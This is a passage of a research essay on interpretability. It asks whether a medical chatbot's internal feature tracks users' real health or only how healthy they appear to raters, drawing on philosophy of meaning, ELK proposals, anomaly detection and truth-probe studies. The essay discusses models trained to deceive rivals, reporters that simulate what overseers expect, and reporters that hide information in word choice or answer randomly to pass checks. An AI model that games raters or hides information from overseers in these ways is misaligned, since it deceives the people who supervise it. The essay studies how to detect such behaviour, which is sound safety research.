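In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language using only its speakers' behaviour. The linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. Quine tied the meaning of such a sentence to the patterns of sensory stimulation that would make the speaker agree or disagree with it. He argued that a complete list of these patterns would still not show whether the word "gavagai" referred to rabbits, to stages in a rabbit's life or to attached parts of rabbits. For the chatbot, the equivalent of stimulation is text, so the feature's meaning would be the set of texts that activate it. That set fits S and A equally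 well until someone finds a text on which they differ.

Donald Davidson objected to basing an account of meaning on sensory stimulation. In *Meaning, Truth and Evidence* (1990), he imagined a man who gets from warthogs the sensations that other people get from rabbits, and who says "gavagai" when a warthog trots by. An interpreter who matched sensations would translate the word as "rabbit", and by that translation the man would be wrong every time. Davidson thought she should match the word to the animal they can both see, because the warthog is the common cause of their responses even though it gives them different sensations.

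This seems to support S, since the rater and the model both respond to the user. However, they also both respond to the transcript, which is their nearest shared cause. If a doctor examined the user in person, the nearest cause she shared with the model would be the user. On Davidson's approach, a feature's agreement with people who have independent evidence is therefore a better reason to interpret the feature as S than its agreement with more readers of the same transcript. The strongest reply on Quine's behalf is that sensory stimulation gives a linguist something definite to compare, whereas Davidson has to assume that the two observers already pick out the same thing as the cause.

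### Looking unharmed and being unharmed

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that nobody can have the concept of looking green without the concept of being green. He describes John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lights. John holds a tie under the lamp and says it is green. In daylight he sees it is blue. He learns to say "it looks green" when he feels inclined to call something green but has reason not to commit himself. People therefore don't build the idea of green things from simpler reports that something "looks green".

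If this is right, a model with the full appearance concept also has the state concept, because "the raters would judge him unharmed" contains "unharmed". One objection is that a network could predict which box the raters will tick without any idea of what the box stands for. Sellars could reply that such a network represents only ticks, not how the user's health appears to anyone. The distinction is reasonable, but a feature that predicts ticks would be just as misleading if a developer labelled it "unharmed".

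Having concepts of both the fact and its appearance doesn't determine which one the feature expresses. In the vault example, the human simulator uses the human's concept of a diamond, but only to work out what the human would say.

### Labels that many interpretations satisfy

In logic, an interpretation assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each general term. Hilary Putnam showed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) how to change these assignments without changing which sentences are true. Suppose there are three users, Ana, Ben and Cara, and only Cara has come to harm.

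| Expression | Intended interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cara |
| "Cara" | Cara | Ana |
| "is unharmed" | Ana and Ben | Ben and Cara |

"Ana is unharmed" is true on both interpretations, since the scrambled one assigns Ben to the name "Ana" and includes him in the set for "unharmed". "Cara is unharmed" is false on both. This works for any number of users and relations, as long as the swap is the same throughout. Labels specify only which sentences are true, and the same sentences are true on both interpretations, so labels cannot show which interpretation is intended.

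Putnam's problem affects even a reporter that honestly translates a predictor's internal state into words and never imitates a human. Training rewards the reporter for true answers, and it could get that reward by connecting "unharmed" to the wrong pattern in the predictor, if that pattern fits all the labels. A larger predictor contains more patterns that might fit. Perfectly labelled conversations also allow a less exotic interpretation, in which every name refers to the usual person but "is unharmed" applies to the users who look unharmed. Putnam's problem is more general than the problem of human simulation, because it would remain even if the reporter had no model of a person.

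The natural reply is that the scrambled interpretation ignores the causal links between names and their bearers. Putnam answered that the expression "causal link" could itself be reinterpreted. His critics responded that the links have to exist, whether or not anyone has a theory of them. Their response seems especially good for a neural network, because researchers can examine how its parts affect one another. A scrambled interpretation might fit every answer but not the calculations that led to it. Checking the calculations would exclude many strange interpretations, but it might not exclude A, because a network can calculate how someone will seem to a rater.

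### Reading a model's attitudes

To know what a chatbot is trying to do, a developer needs more than the content of one feature. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers work towards "thought logging", a record of a system's most important judgments and goals over time. Each entry would combine a proposition, such as "the user will be well next month", with an attitude towards it, such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence. Knowing only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active doesn't show whether the model is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

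For the man with the tablets, a useful log might record that the model is 30 percent confident that he will be well and 90 percent confident that the raters will approve, along with a goal. An entry with only the concept "unharmed" would not show which of these the model was considering. Some features may not represent any of these. Chalmers points out that a feature that is active when a model flatters someone need not be a concept of flattery. Similarly, a feature that is active when the chatbot reassures people might be part of a habit.

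According to Chalmers, most theories of content rely on information, on use, or on both. Probes measure information, and researchers can check a probe's results by changing the activity it finds and observing how the network uses it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, researchers used a probe to find the activity that seemed to represent a black piece on a certain square. When they changed that activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. They could train this probe because they knew the true board position. With the chatbot, researchers often know only how the user's condition seemed to someone. Chalmers adds that it is not obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

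Facts outside the network may also matter. Many philosophers accept that what a thought refers to depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. A log could include information about those surroundings, or it could record only "narrow content", which depends solely on what is inside the system. An entry in a narrow log might use "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". Two networks with the same weights and activity would always have the same narrow log, even if different things had determined their rewards. Chalmers expects this research to take decades, and there is no complete theory of content for it to apply.

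### A feature with no definite meaning

Philosophers have not agreed on a theory that separates the causes that give a state its content from its other causes. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, said the accepted view there was that such theories had failed. The post's author thought they had made important progress. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Fodor's complaint that biological functions leave content indeterminate, which he regarded as a serious fault in a theory.

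For some representations, there may be no answer to whether they are about the fact or the appearance. Before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, people called both minerals jade, and there is little reason to think a trader then meant one rather than the other. Similarly, a chatbot that has seen only conversations in which the user's actual condition (S) matches his apparent condition (A) could have a feature that is definitely about his condition, and not about the weather, for example, but not definitely about either S or A.

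Such a feature would still be either active or inactive when the man with the tablets wrote in, but its response might depend on incidental details of his wording. It might track the user's health in questions about drug interactions and the raters' opinion in conversations about suicide. Further training could then give it a definite meaning, either the user's health or the raters' opinion.

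## Which tests could show what a feature tracks?

Neander's theory and Fodor's both depend on what a state would do if its usual causes did not occur together. Researchers can create many such situations for a language model, because they choose every word it reads and can alter its activations while it runs. They can separately vary the user's health, his appearance and the people judging him, and look at what the model then does with the feature.

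### Separating cases and a small regression

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the medical chatbot's activations and scales its activity to lie between 0 and 1. She collects conversations of all four kinds and averages the activity for each kind. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Users | Is unharmed (S) | Looks unharmed (A) | Average activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unharmed, and look it | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
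| Harmed, and look it | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Harmed, but look unharmed | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Unharmed, but look harmed | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

She then fits the equation

activity = c + aS + bA,

where S is 1 for an unharmed user and A is 1 for a user who looks unharmed to the raters. The fit gives c = 0.05, a = 0.25 and b = 0.65. Being unharmed adds 0.25, both for users who look harmed (from 0.05 to 0.30) and for users who look unharmed (from 0.70 to 0.95). Looking unharmed adds 0.65. The feature therefore mostly tracks appearance, although the user's health also has some effect.

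If she had only the conversations in which S and A agree, she could work out that c = 0.05 and a + b = 0.90, but not how to divide the 0.90 between a and b. A pure state concept (a = 0.90, b = 0) and a pure appearance concept (a = 0, b = 0.90) would both fit perfectly.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates the same ambiguity with a simple game. A model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, and is supposed to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, so the prescribed answer matches the true bit only with allies. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one model, a probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals, while a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

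The averages in the table can hide differences between users. An average of 0.70 could mean that the feature is moderately active for every harmed user who looks well, or that it is fully active for most of them and inactive for the rest. In the second case, it might track the raters' opinion in questions about antidepressants and the user's health in questions about blood pressure. A property that the researcher didn't record could also explain the pattern. If every harmed user who looks well also thanks the chatbot warmly, the feature might track thanks.

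Another problem with invented conversations is that the model may recognise them as tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro who most likely wrote the prompts in a well-known honesty test. AI safety researchers were among its most common answers. If the chatbot treats a poisoned user as fictional, even a genuine state concept might stay active for him, since no real person has been harmed.

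### When the measurements are noisy

Errors in measuring A can make an appearance concept look like a state concept. Suppose a feature depends only on appearance, with an activity of 0.95 for users who look unharmed and 0.05 for the others. Suppose also that half the users are harmed, that 90 percent of users look the way they are, and that the record is wrong 10 percent of the time about how a user generally looks to raters. Out of 100 harmed users, 10 look unharmed, and the record is correct for 9 of them. The other 90 look harmed, but the record wrongly lists 9 of them as looking unharmed. So of the 18 harmed users recorded as looking unharmed, who appear to be separating cases, half are mistakes in the record.

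The feature's average activity is 0.50 both for this group and for unharmed users whom the record describes as looking harmed. Fitting the equation to the four averages gives a and b of about 0.44 each. The researcher would conclude that the feature tracks health as much as appearance, even though it doesn't track health.

More conversations would only make her more confident in the wrong answer. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) studied this problem in psychology, where researchers often use regression to argue that one trait matters even after accounting for a related one. They found that false positives were most common with large samples and moderately reliable measurements, sometimes at rates approaching 100 percent. They recommend statistical models that include the measurement error. The researcher could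 also have more raters read each separating case, which would remove many of the mistakes.

### Changing what the raters know

Another test keeps the user's health the same and changes the observer. For the man with the blood-pressure tablets, one version of the prompt could say that lay raters will review the conversation, and another that a cardiologist will. If the feature represents the reviewer's verdict, it should be less active in the version with the cardiologist. A state concept should be equally active in both.

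The researcher only needs to know that the choice of reviewer doesn't affect whether the man will have a stroke, so she can run this test even on conversations where nobody can determine the truth.

Smith and colleagues describe a similar test for animals. A dog whines at the door as if it needs to go out, and then plays in the garden. It may whine to make its owner believe it needs to go out, or only because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, that suggests a learned habit.

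Language models can track what an observer has seen. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short stories in which, for example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The models completed a sentence about the colour Carol thinks the cup is. When the researchers changed the story so that Carol saw only Ben, the answer switched in about 99 percent of cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers used probes to read a character's belief and the true state of the story separately.

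A feature that responds to the change of reviewer could still be a state concept. Hospitals consult cardiologists when they suspect heart trouble, so the cardiologist's involvement is evidence that the man is in danger. The prompt could prevent this inference by saying that reviewers are chosen at random. A feature that doesn't respond might represent the verdict of the raters who supplied the training rewards, whoever the prompt mentions, rather than the man's state.

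Where in the network the researcher looks also matters. Steele and colleagues found that one part of the activations stored the colour in the same way for a belief and for a fact. Another part, at the end of the question, selected which of the two the model reported. A chatbot might similarly use the same pattern to represent "unharmed" in both the user's health and the raters' opinion. Testing only that pattern could not show which of them the chatbot relies on when it gives advice.

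### Changing the facts behind the same transcript

The researcher can also change the facts while keeping the raters' evidence the same. The model's input still has to change, because identical inputs produce identical activations, so she could let the chatbot read the user's medical record and show the raters only the conversation. She would write two versions with the same conversation, word for word. In one, the record says that the user's kidneys are healthy, and in the other it says that they are failing, which makes the recommended dose dangerous. S should differ between the two versions while A stays the same.

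A real state concept can fail this test if the model doesn't know that the drug is dangerous for people with kidney failure. A feature that passes might still represent the opinion of a doctor who has read the record.

A group of proposals in the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge would have built this comparison into training. They used pairs of worlds in which the camera shows the same picture, but the diamond is safe in one world, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answer in both worlds and a direct translator does not, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the picture stays the same.

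The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can get this reward by answering at random. Suppose people who saw the picture would think a theft 10 percent likely. The reporter could use irrelevant details of the predictor's state to generate random numbers, and answer "stolen" in 10 percent of cases. Its answers would then vary between worlds with the same picture, but it would answer "stolen" equally often whether or not the diamond was gone. The developers could notice this only if they knew in which worlds the diamond had been stolen.

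Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers would help much less. But the reporter could hide information for the second system in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent would make hiding information harder, though the Alignment Research Center thought it might still be possible.

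### Hospital bills and ratings

A feature that represents the user's health should affect the model's predictions about his health. The researcher could increase the feature's activity while the model reads the conversation with the man on blood-pressure tablets, then have it predict his hospital bills for the next month and the raters' verdict. If the feature is a state concept, the predicted bills should fall. If it is an appearance concept, the predicted verdict should improve and the predicted bills should stay about the same. The bills are more informative than the verdict because a model that predicts the man is well might also predict that he will look well.

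This test needs no labels, because the researcher compares the model's predictions with one another, not with the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a simpler example, in which a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that it was using the representation.

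Strongly changing a network's activations can put it into a state it would never reach by itself. More natural tests are to copy activity from another conversation, or to remove the feature from an ordinary run and see which predictions get worse. When Steele and colleagues removed the pattern that selected beliefs from ordinary runs of one model, the model's accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 percent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. At the word for the colour, a probe perfectly distinguished sentences about beliefs from sentences about facts, but the part of the activations there that controlled the answer did not distinguish them.

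Bills are also only a record. A harmed user who avoids doctors has no bills, so the feature might mean "no hospital will treat him". That explanation would be less plausible if the feature also affected the model's predictions about his blood tests and whether he goes back to work.

A proposal in the contest applied the same idea to reporters. Developers would make the smallest change to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to one question, let the predictor recalculate everything that follows, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that treats signs of such a change as a coded description of the hypothetical case and then gives the answers a human would expect. A network would be unlikely to learn this unless training included such changes, so the test is more convincing if training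 never rewarded the reporter for passing it.

### Four standards for beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, before anyone treats it as a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | Does it separate S from A? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly correct where the model should know the answer and the researchers do know it | Only if the data contain separating cases |
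| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it | Only if the observer's judgments are incoherent |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for different subjects | No |
| Use | The model relies on it in the way one would expect of a belief | Yes, if the researcher examines consequences that depend on the fact |

Accuracy is hard to test on contested questions, so researchers use settled ones. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such data, including being accepted by scientists and being both true and easy to verify online. In their earlier tests, a probe was over 80 percent accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when they added sentences with "not". They consider negations easy to add to a dataset but expect other coincidences to be harder to remove.

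Researchers can test whether a feature is coherent without knowing any answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a feature gives for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Raters' verdicts sometimes fail this test. If a rater may answer "unsure", the probabilities that she marks a user "harmed" and "unharmed" can add up to less than 1. A feature whose probabilities fall short in the same way probably represents verdicts. A feature that passes could represent either the facts or a careful observer's beliefs about them, because those beliefs are coherent too.

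Uniformity would allow researchers to use a representation in areas where they don't know the truth. But a representation of what a panel of experts believes could be just as uniform as a representation of the truth. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence that current models lack a single direction for truth, even for closely related sentences.

Testing how a model uses a feature comes closest to separating the two concepts, but what a model does also depends on its goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a model whether its goal is to inform people or to deceive them. A chatbot whose only goal is good ratings might still use S to predict which harms the raters will notice.

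A feature could meet all four standards and still be an appearance concept, because a prediction of the raters' verdict can meet them as a belief about the raters. The standards help to establish that a model believes something, but establishing what it believes still requires cases where the fact and its appearance differ.

### The usual reason for a good result

Labelled separating cases are hard to collect, and in November 2022 Paul Christiano proposed a method that doesn't need them. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, he suggests looking at why a model predicts a good result. Developers first gather many situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. They then look for an explanation of how the model's calculations lead it to predict that picture, such as that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.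 When the model predicts the same picture in a new situation, they check whether this explanation still applies.

Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of the video. The picture is unchanged only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails. Christiano argues that the explanation fails even if the fake is an exact atomic replica, because the atoms did not stay in place by themselves.

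In practice, good results may have many usual reasons, and the training situations may include a little tampering. Let ε be larger than the share of tampering. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good results could be the complete set of legitimate ones. Christiano's rule is to distrust a new result if even one such set fails to explain it. For example, suppose three legitimate reasons account for 70, 29.7 and 0.3 percent of the good results, and ε is 1 percent. The two common reasons together account for 99.7 percent, so the rule flags any result that depends on the rare one. Christiano expects such false alarms to be manageable.

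He is more concerned about good results that come about in a new way. During training, the diamond may have been safe only because nobody tried to steal it. When the AI system later stops a real robber with a clever defence, the method might flag this as readily as it would flag tampering.

Christiano's remedy requires two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, both give good readings because the diamond is safe, which explains why they agree. The same explanation holds when a clever defence keeps the diamond safe. If a robber tampers with each sensor, that explanation no longer applies, and the developers can explain both readings without assuming that the diamond is safe. With only one sensor, Christiano sees no way to distinguish the diamond's safety from the other steps that lead to a good reading.

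For the chatbot, the two sensors might be the raters' verdict and a later blood test. The proposal would have trouble with harms that raters often miss. If 2 percent of good ratings occur because the harm appears only after the conversation ends, that is one of the usual reasons for a good rating. To flag it, the developers would have to set ε above 2 percent, and the rule would then also flag many legitimate reasons that are just as rare.

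When Christiano wrote, nobody had a satisfactory definition of an explanation, and he thought that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. He suggested practising on small examples, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A pattern called a glider can cross the grid and set off two sensors in turn, but two unrelated gliders can produce the same readings by coincidence. Johnston and colleagues later tested anomaly detectors on language models and found none that worked for every model and task (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025).

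### Cases that nobody can check

The most worrying harms are those that no rater, pharmacist or follow-up call would detect, so nobody can label them. Changing the observer or examining the model's other predictions doesn't require labels, but the results are hard to interpret without some cases where the truth is known. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about detectors of deliberate deception by AI systems. They accept that a detector developed on simple examples might work on serious ones, but argue that nobody can test this without serious examples that researchers can label confidently.

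Ordinary statistics doesn't solve the problem, because the checkable cases aren't a random sample of all cases. They are the cases in which someone can find out the truth, so a well-informed observer would be right about them. A feature's record on them may therefore not be a good guide to the rest.

A better reason to extend the results would be that the feature works the same way in both groups. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector can generalise only if the cases share a consistent mechanism, which may not exist. For instance, a chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any internal feature for this tactic, because it finds each move by a separate search. Suppose the researcher traced how the chatbot's feature arises and found that it depends on a drug's effects on the body, with no step that predicts what a reader would think. If she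 found the same calculation in a case that nobody can check, she would have some reason to trust the feature there. Finding the same mechanism is not enough by itself, since a human simulator may also work the same way in every case.

A probe's success on one kind of question is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.947 on the kind of statement it was trained on and at most 0.528 on citations. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on easy comparisons of numbers and used it to judge whether political statements were accurate. Its judgments matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. They warn that such a failure could go unnoticed without correct labels.

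Researchers can imitate the difficult situation with questions whose answers they know but the raters don't. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes one such task, in which a model reads two blog posts and predicts which one a man wrote. The dataset records the answer, and language models are far better at the task than people. A feature that tracks human opinion should therefore do noticeably worse than one that tracks the facts.

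A medical version could use drugs whose dangers doctors discovered only recently, and a model whose training text ends before the discovery. No expert could have labelled those conversations correctly before then. If the feature was still inactive for the harmed users, it would be tracking more than the expert opinion of the day. But this test would include only harms that someone eventually discovered, which may be easier for a model to recognise than undiscovered ones.

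## What have probes for truth turned out to track?

Researchers have tried to separate a state concept from an appearance concept more often for truth than for any other property. Here the fact is whether a statement is true, and the appearance is what an expert, a character in the prompt or the model itself would say about it. Truth is convenient to study because many statements have settled answers, so researchers can write cases where the two differ without waiting to learn an outcome. Several probes built to detect truth turned out to track something else, such as a character's opinion or whether a reply followed its instructions.

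### Truth without labels

A probe fitted to people's labels may reproduce their mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no labels at all. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two texts, one that answers yes and one that answers no. From the activations for each text they subtract the average for all "yes" texts or all "no" texts, so that the word itself no longer distinguishes them. A probe then turns the activations into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" text and p⁻ for the "no" text. Fitting minimises the average of

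[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small when one of them is near zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, this probe was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2 percent of the time, and a probe fitted with correct labels was right 83.7 percent of the time. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe seemed to pick up information inside the model about which answers were correct, rather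 than which answers the model would give. The method cannot tell which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading scored higher.

However, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the same formula. For example, if a probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for every question with an odd number, both terms are zero. The proof doesn't establish that fitting will find such a probe, or that a single direction could express it. Which probe the method finds depends on what stands out most in the activations.

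Farquhar and colleagues therefore added other prominent features to the text. They trained probes to sort film reviews into positive and negative, with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each text. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes sorted the two words perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and included her opinion of the review, which was randomly set to positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. In a third version, the prompt only explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. For texts about companies, nearly half the probes matched her answer and the others matched the correct one, although the probes differed only in their random starting points.

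These probes were not tracking truth, and they may not have been tracking opinions either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the second version might only have detected whether the word in Alice's line matched the word at the end of the text. A probe fitted with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the information about the reviews was still present.

Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. Adding more rules of logic would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but a person's beliefs can satisfy those rules as well as the truth does. They also think a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features that represent the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people. If so, a search for a feature that behaves like knowledge could find any of these.

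### What characters in a story believe

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories to study whether models have such features. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and fitted probes to the attention heads of a small model, Mistral-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a network that move information from one word to another. One set of probes was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether Noor would think so.

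Probes could read the truth from many attention heads. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but they were over 80 percent accurate on a group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both the truth and Noor's belief, so the model could represent a fact and a false belief about it at the same time.

Without intervention, the model made poor use of this. It answered 95 percent of questions correctly when the character had seen the change, but only 33 percent when she hadn't. GPT-4, also without intervention, got 98 percent of these harder questions right. Pushing the model's activations towards "the character believes this" had almost no effect. Pushing them towards "the character believes this and it is false", a direction that separates the belief from the fact, raised the score on the harder questions from 33 to 66 percent but lowered it on the easier ones from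 95 to 85 percent. Random pushes had no effect.

A later study of much larger models, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), describes how the calculation might work. It used stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. While reading, the model marks each character, container and drink by its order of appearance, and stores the three marks together at the word for the drink. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model uses the marks for Carla and the cup to look up "second drink", then uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

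The evidence comes from copying activations between stories. In the original story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink mentioned. In another story, it is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last position of the second prompt into the first prompt. When they did this in layers after the 56th of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and doesn't appear in the other. The middle layers evidently held "first drink" and not the name of any drink. If the prompt adds that Carla can see Bob, the model makes a further mark for that relation and uses it to look up what Bob did.

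On this account, the model stores who did what and who could see it, then works out Carla's belief when a question requires it, so it doesn't need to keep a finished record of her beliefs. That fits the finding by Steele and colleagues that beliefs and facts can share one store, with a separate part selecting between them. It also complicates the search for A in the medical chatbot, because a probe applied mid-conversation might miss the raters' verdict even if the chatbot could readily work it out.

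These experiments show the ability only in very regular stories that the models answered correctly. They don't show that a model applies it to its own raters. Noor is wrong about the milk because she didn't see the swap, whereas a lay rater reads everything the man with the blood-pressure tablets wrote and is wrong because she doesn't know enough medicine. Predicting the rater's mistake is a different task from predicting Noor's.

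### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

Probes fitted with labels worked despite Farquhar and colleagues' distractions. A harder test is to fit them where the model answers truthfully and use them where it doesn't. To run this test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight language models with twelve tasks, to answer correctly if the prompt named Alice and wrongly if it named Bob. Bob's mistakes followed a rule. For instance, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, and he called a review positive if it contained any of 2,000 positive words.

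The researchers fitted probes to the Alice prompts and applied them to the Bob prompts. They scored each probe on a scale where 0 percent meant it followed Bob's answers and 100 percent meant it did as well as a probe on Alice's answers. The best method scored 89 percent. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it scored 75 percent, with an AUROC of 0.79 (0.53 corresponds to 0 percent and 0.87 to 100 percent).

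These results came from the middle layers. Nearer the output, probes sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth. The truth could still be decoded from the final layer, where a probe fitted with correct labels to Bob's own prompts reached 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Mallen and colleagues note that probes can track the model's answer because it is identical to the right answer on Alice's prompts, so a probe fitted there could be tracking either.

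Training all of a model's weights, instead of a small add-on, also lowered the best method's figure on the hard questions from 76 to 69 percent. Bob's rules were shallow, which probably helped the method. Training that rewards a model for predicting real raters over many tasks might alter more of the network than training on a rule about first digits does.

Not every model has a single direction for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier probes had failed on sentences containing "not", and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the cause in the models. It fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On one topic, probes could score perfectly on the trained network but scored only 0.50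 to 0.58 on a network with random weights, so training had created what the probes detected.

Beating chance is an easy standard to meet, though, and the topics were ones like chemical symbols and the locations of cities, where the truth matches the contents of any reference book. A direction that works for negated sentences is a better candidate for representing truth than one that doesn't, but it could still track whether a sentence matches an encyclopedia.

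### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu designed a game to study the ambiguity that Mallen and colleagues mentioned in passing. In the game, a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In the main version, the model answers with a letter, and each prompt gives a new code for the letters, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
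|---|---|---|
| **Secret bit** | 1 | 1 |
| **Prescribed answer** | 1 | 0 |
| **Letter, if L means 0 and K means 1** | K | L |

With allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer give identical labels, so fitting a probe to either one produces the same probe. Nothing in the data supports calling it a probe for truth rather than a probe for the prescribed answer.

With rivals, the labels are opposites. Swapping one set for the other turns every pair of conversations that a probe ranks correctly into a pair that it ranks wrongly. For one probe on the rival conversations, therefore,

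AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

When the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposite in every test case, a probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1, at any layer and whatever the model represents. A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu argues that a truth probe's falling below chance on a deceptive model is not enough to show that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Other researchers had reported such scores, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that their reports were mistaken. Likewise, if a developer tests an "unharmed" probe only on separating cases, its AUROC for users' health and its AUROC for the raters' verdicts must add up to 1.

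Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals, with a reward of 1.5 for each false answer and −2 for each truthful one, until it did so every time. At the final layer, probes fitted to conversations with allies averaged the 0.006 mentioned earlier over three training runs, while probes fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals averaged 1.000. As in the experiments with Alice and Bob, a probe fitted only where the labels agreed followed the truth in earlier layers but reversed closer to the output.

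Ally-fitted probes don't always reverse. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the secret was, they scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret bit. The reversed probes may have been tracking the answer the model was about to give, since that answer was unrelated to the secret in these two models. The main experiment can't test this, because a model that makes no mistakes always gives the prescribed answer. Across all the models, neither the rate of deception nor the model's confidence predicted the probes' scores.

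In another experiment, which didn't change the model's weights, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe to the ally conversations under each. The probes' scores on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. But a probe fitted once, under a reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 throughout. Under one instruction, the new probe and the unchanged one were both perfect on ally conversations, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. A developer who refits an "unharmed" probe after every update could similarly mistake a change in the probe for a change in the chatbot. Leaving a probe unchanged isn't always safer, though. In a version of the game where the model had to work out the secret, probes carried over from the original version scored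 as low as 0.282, while new ones reached 1.000.

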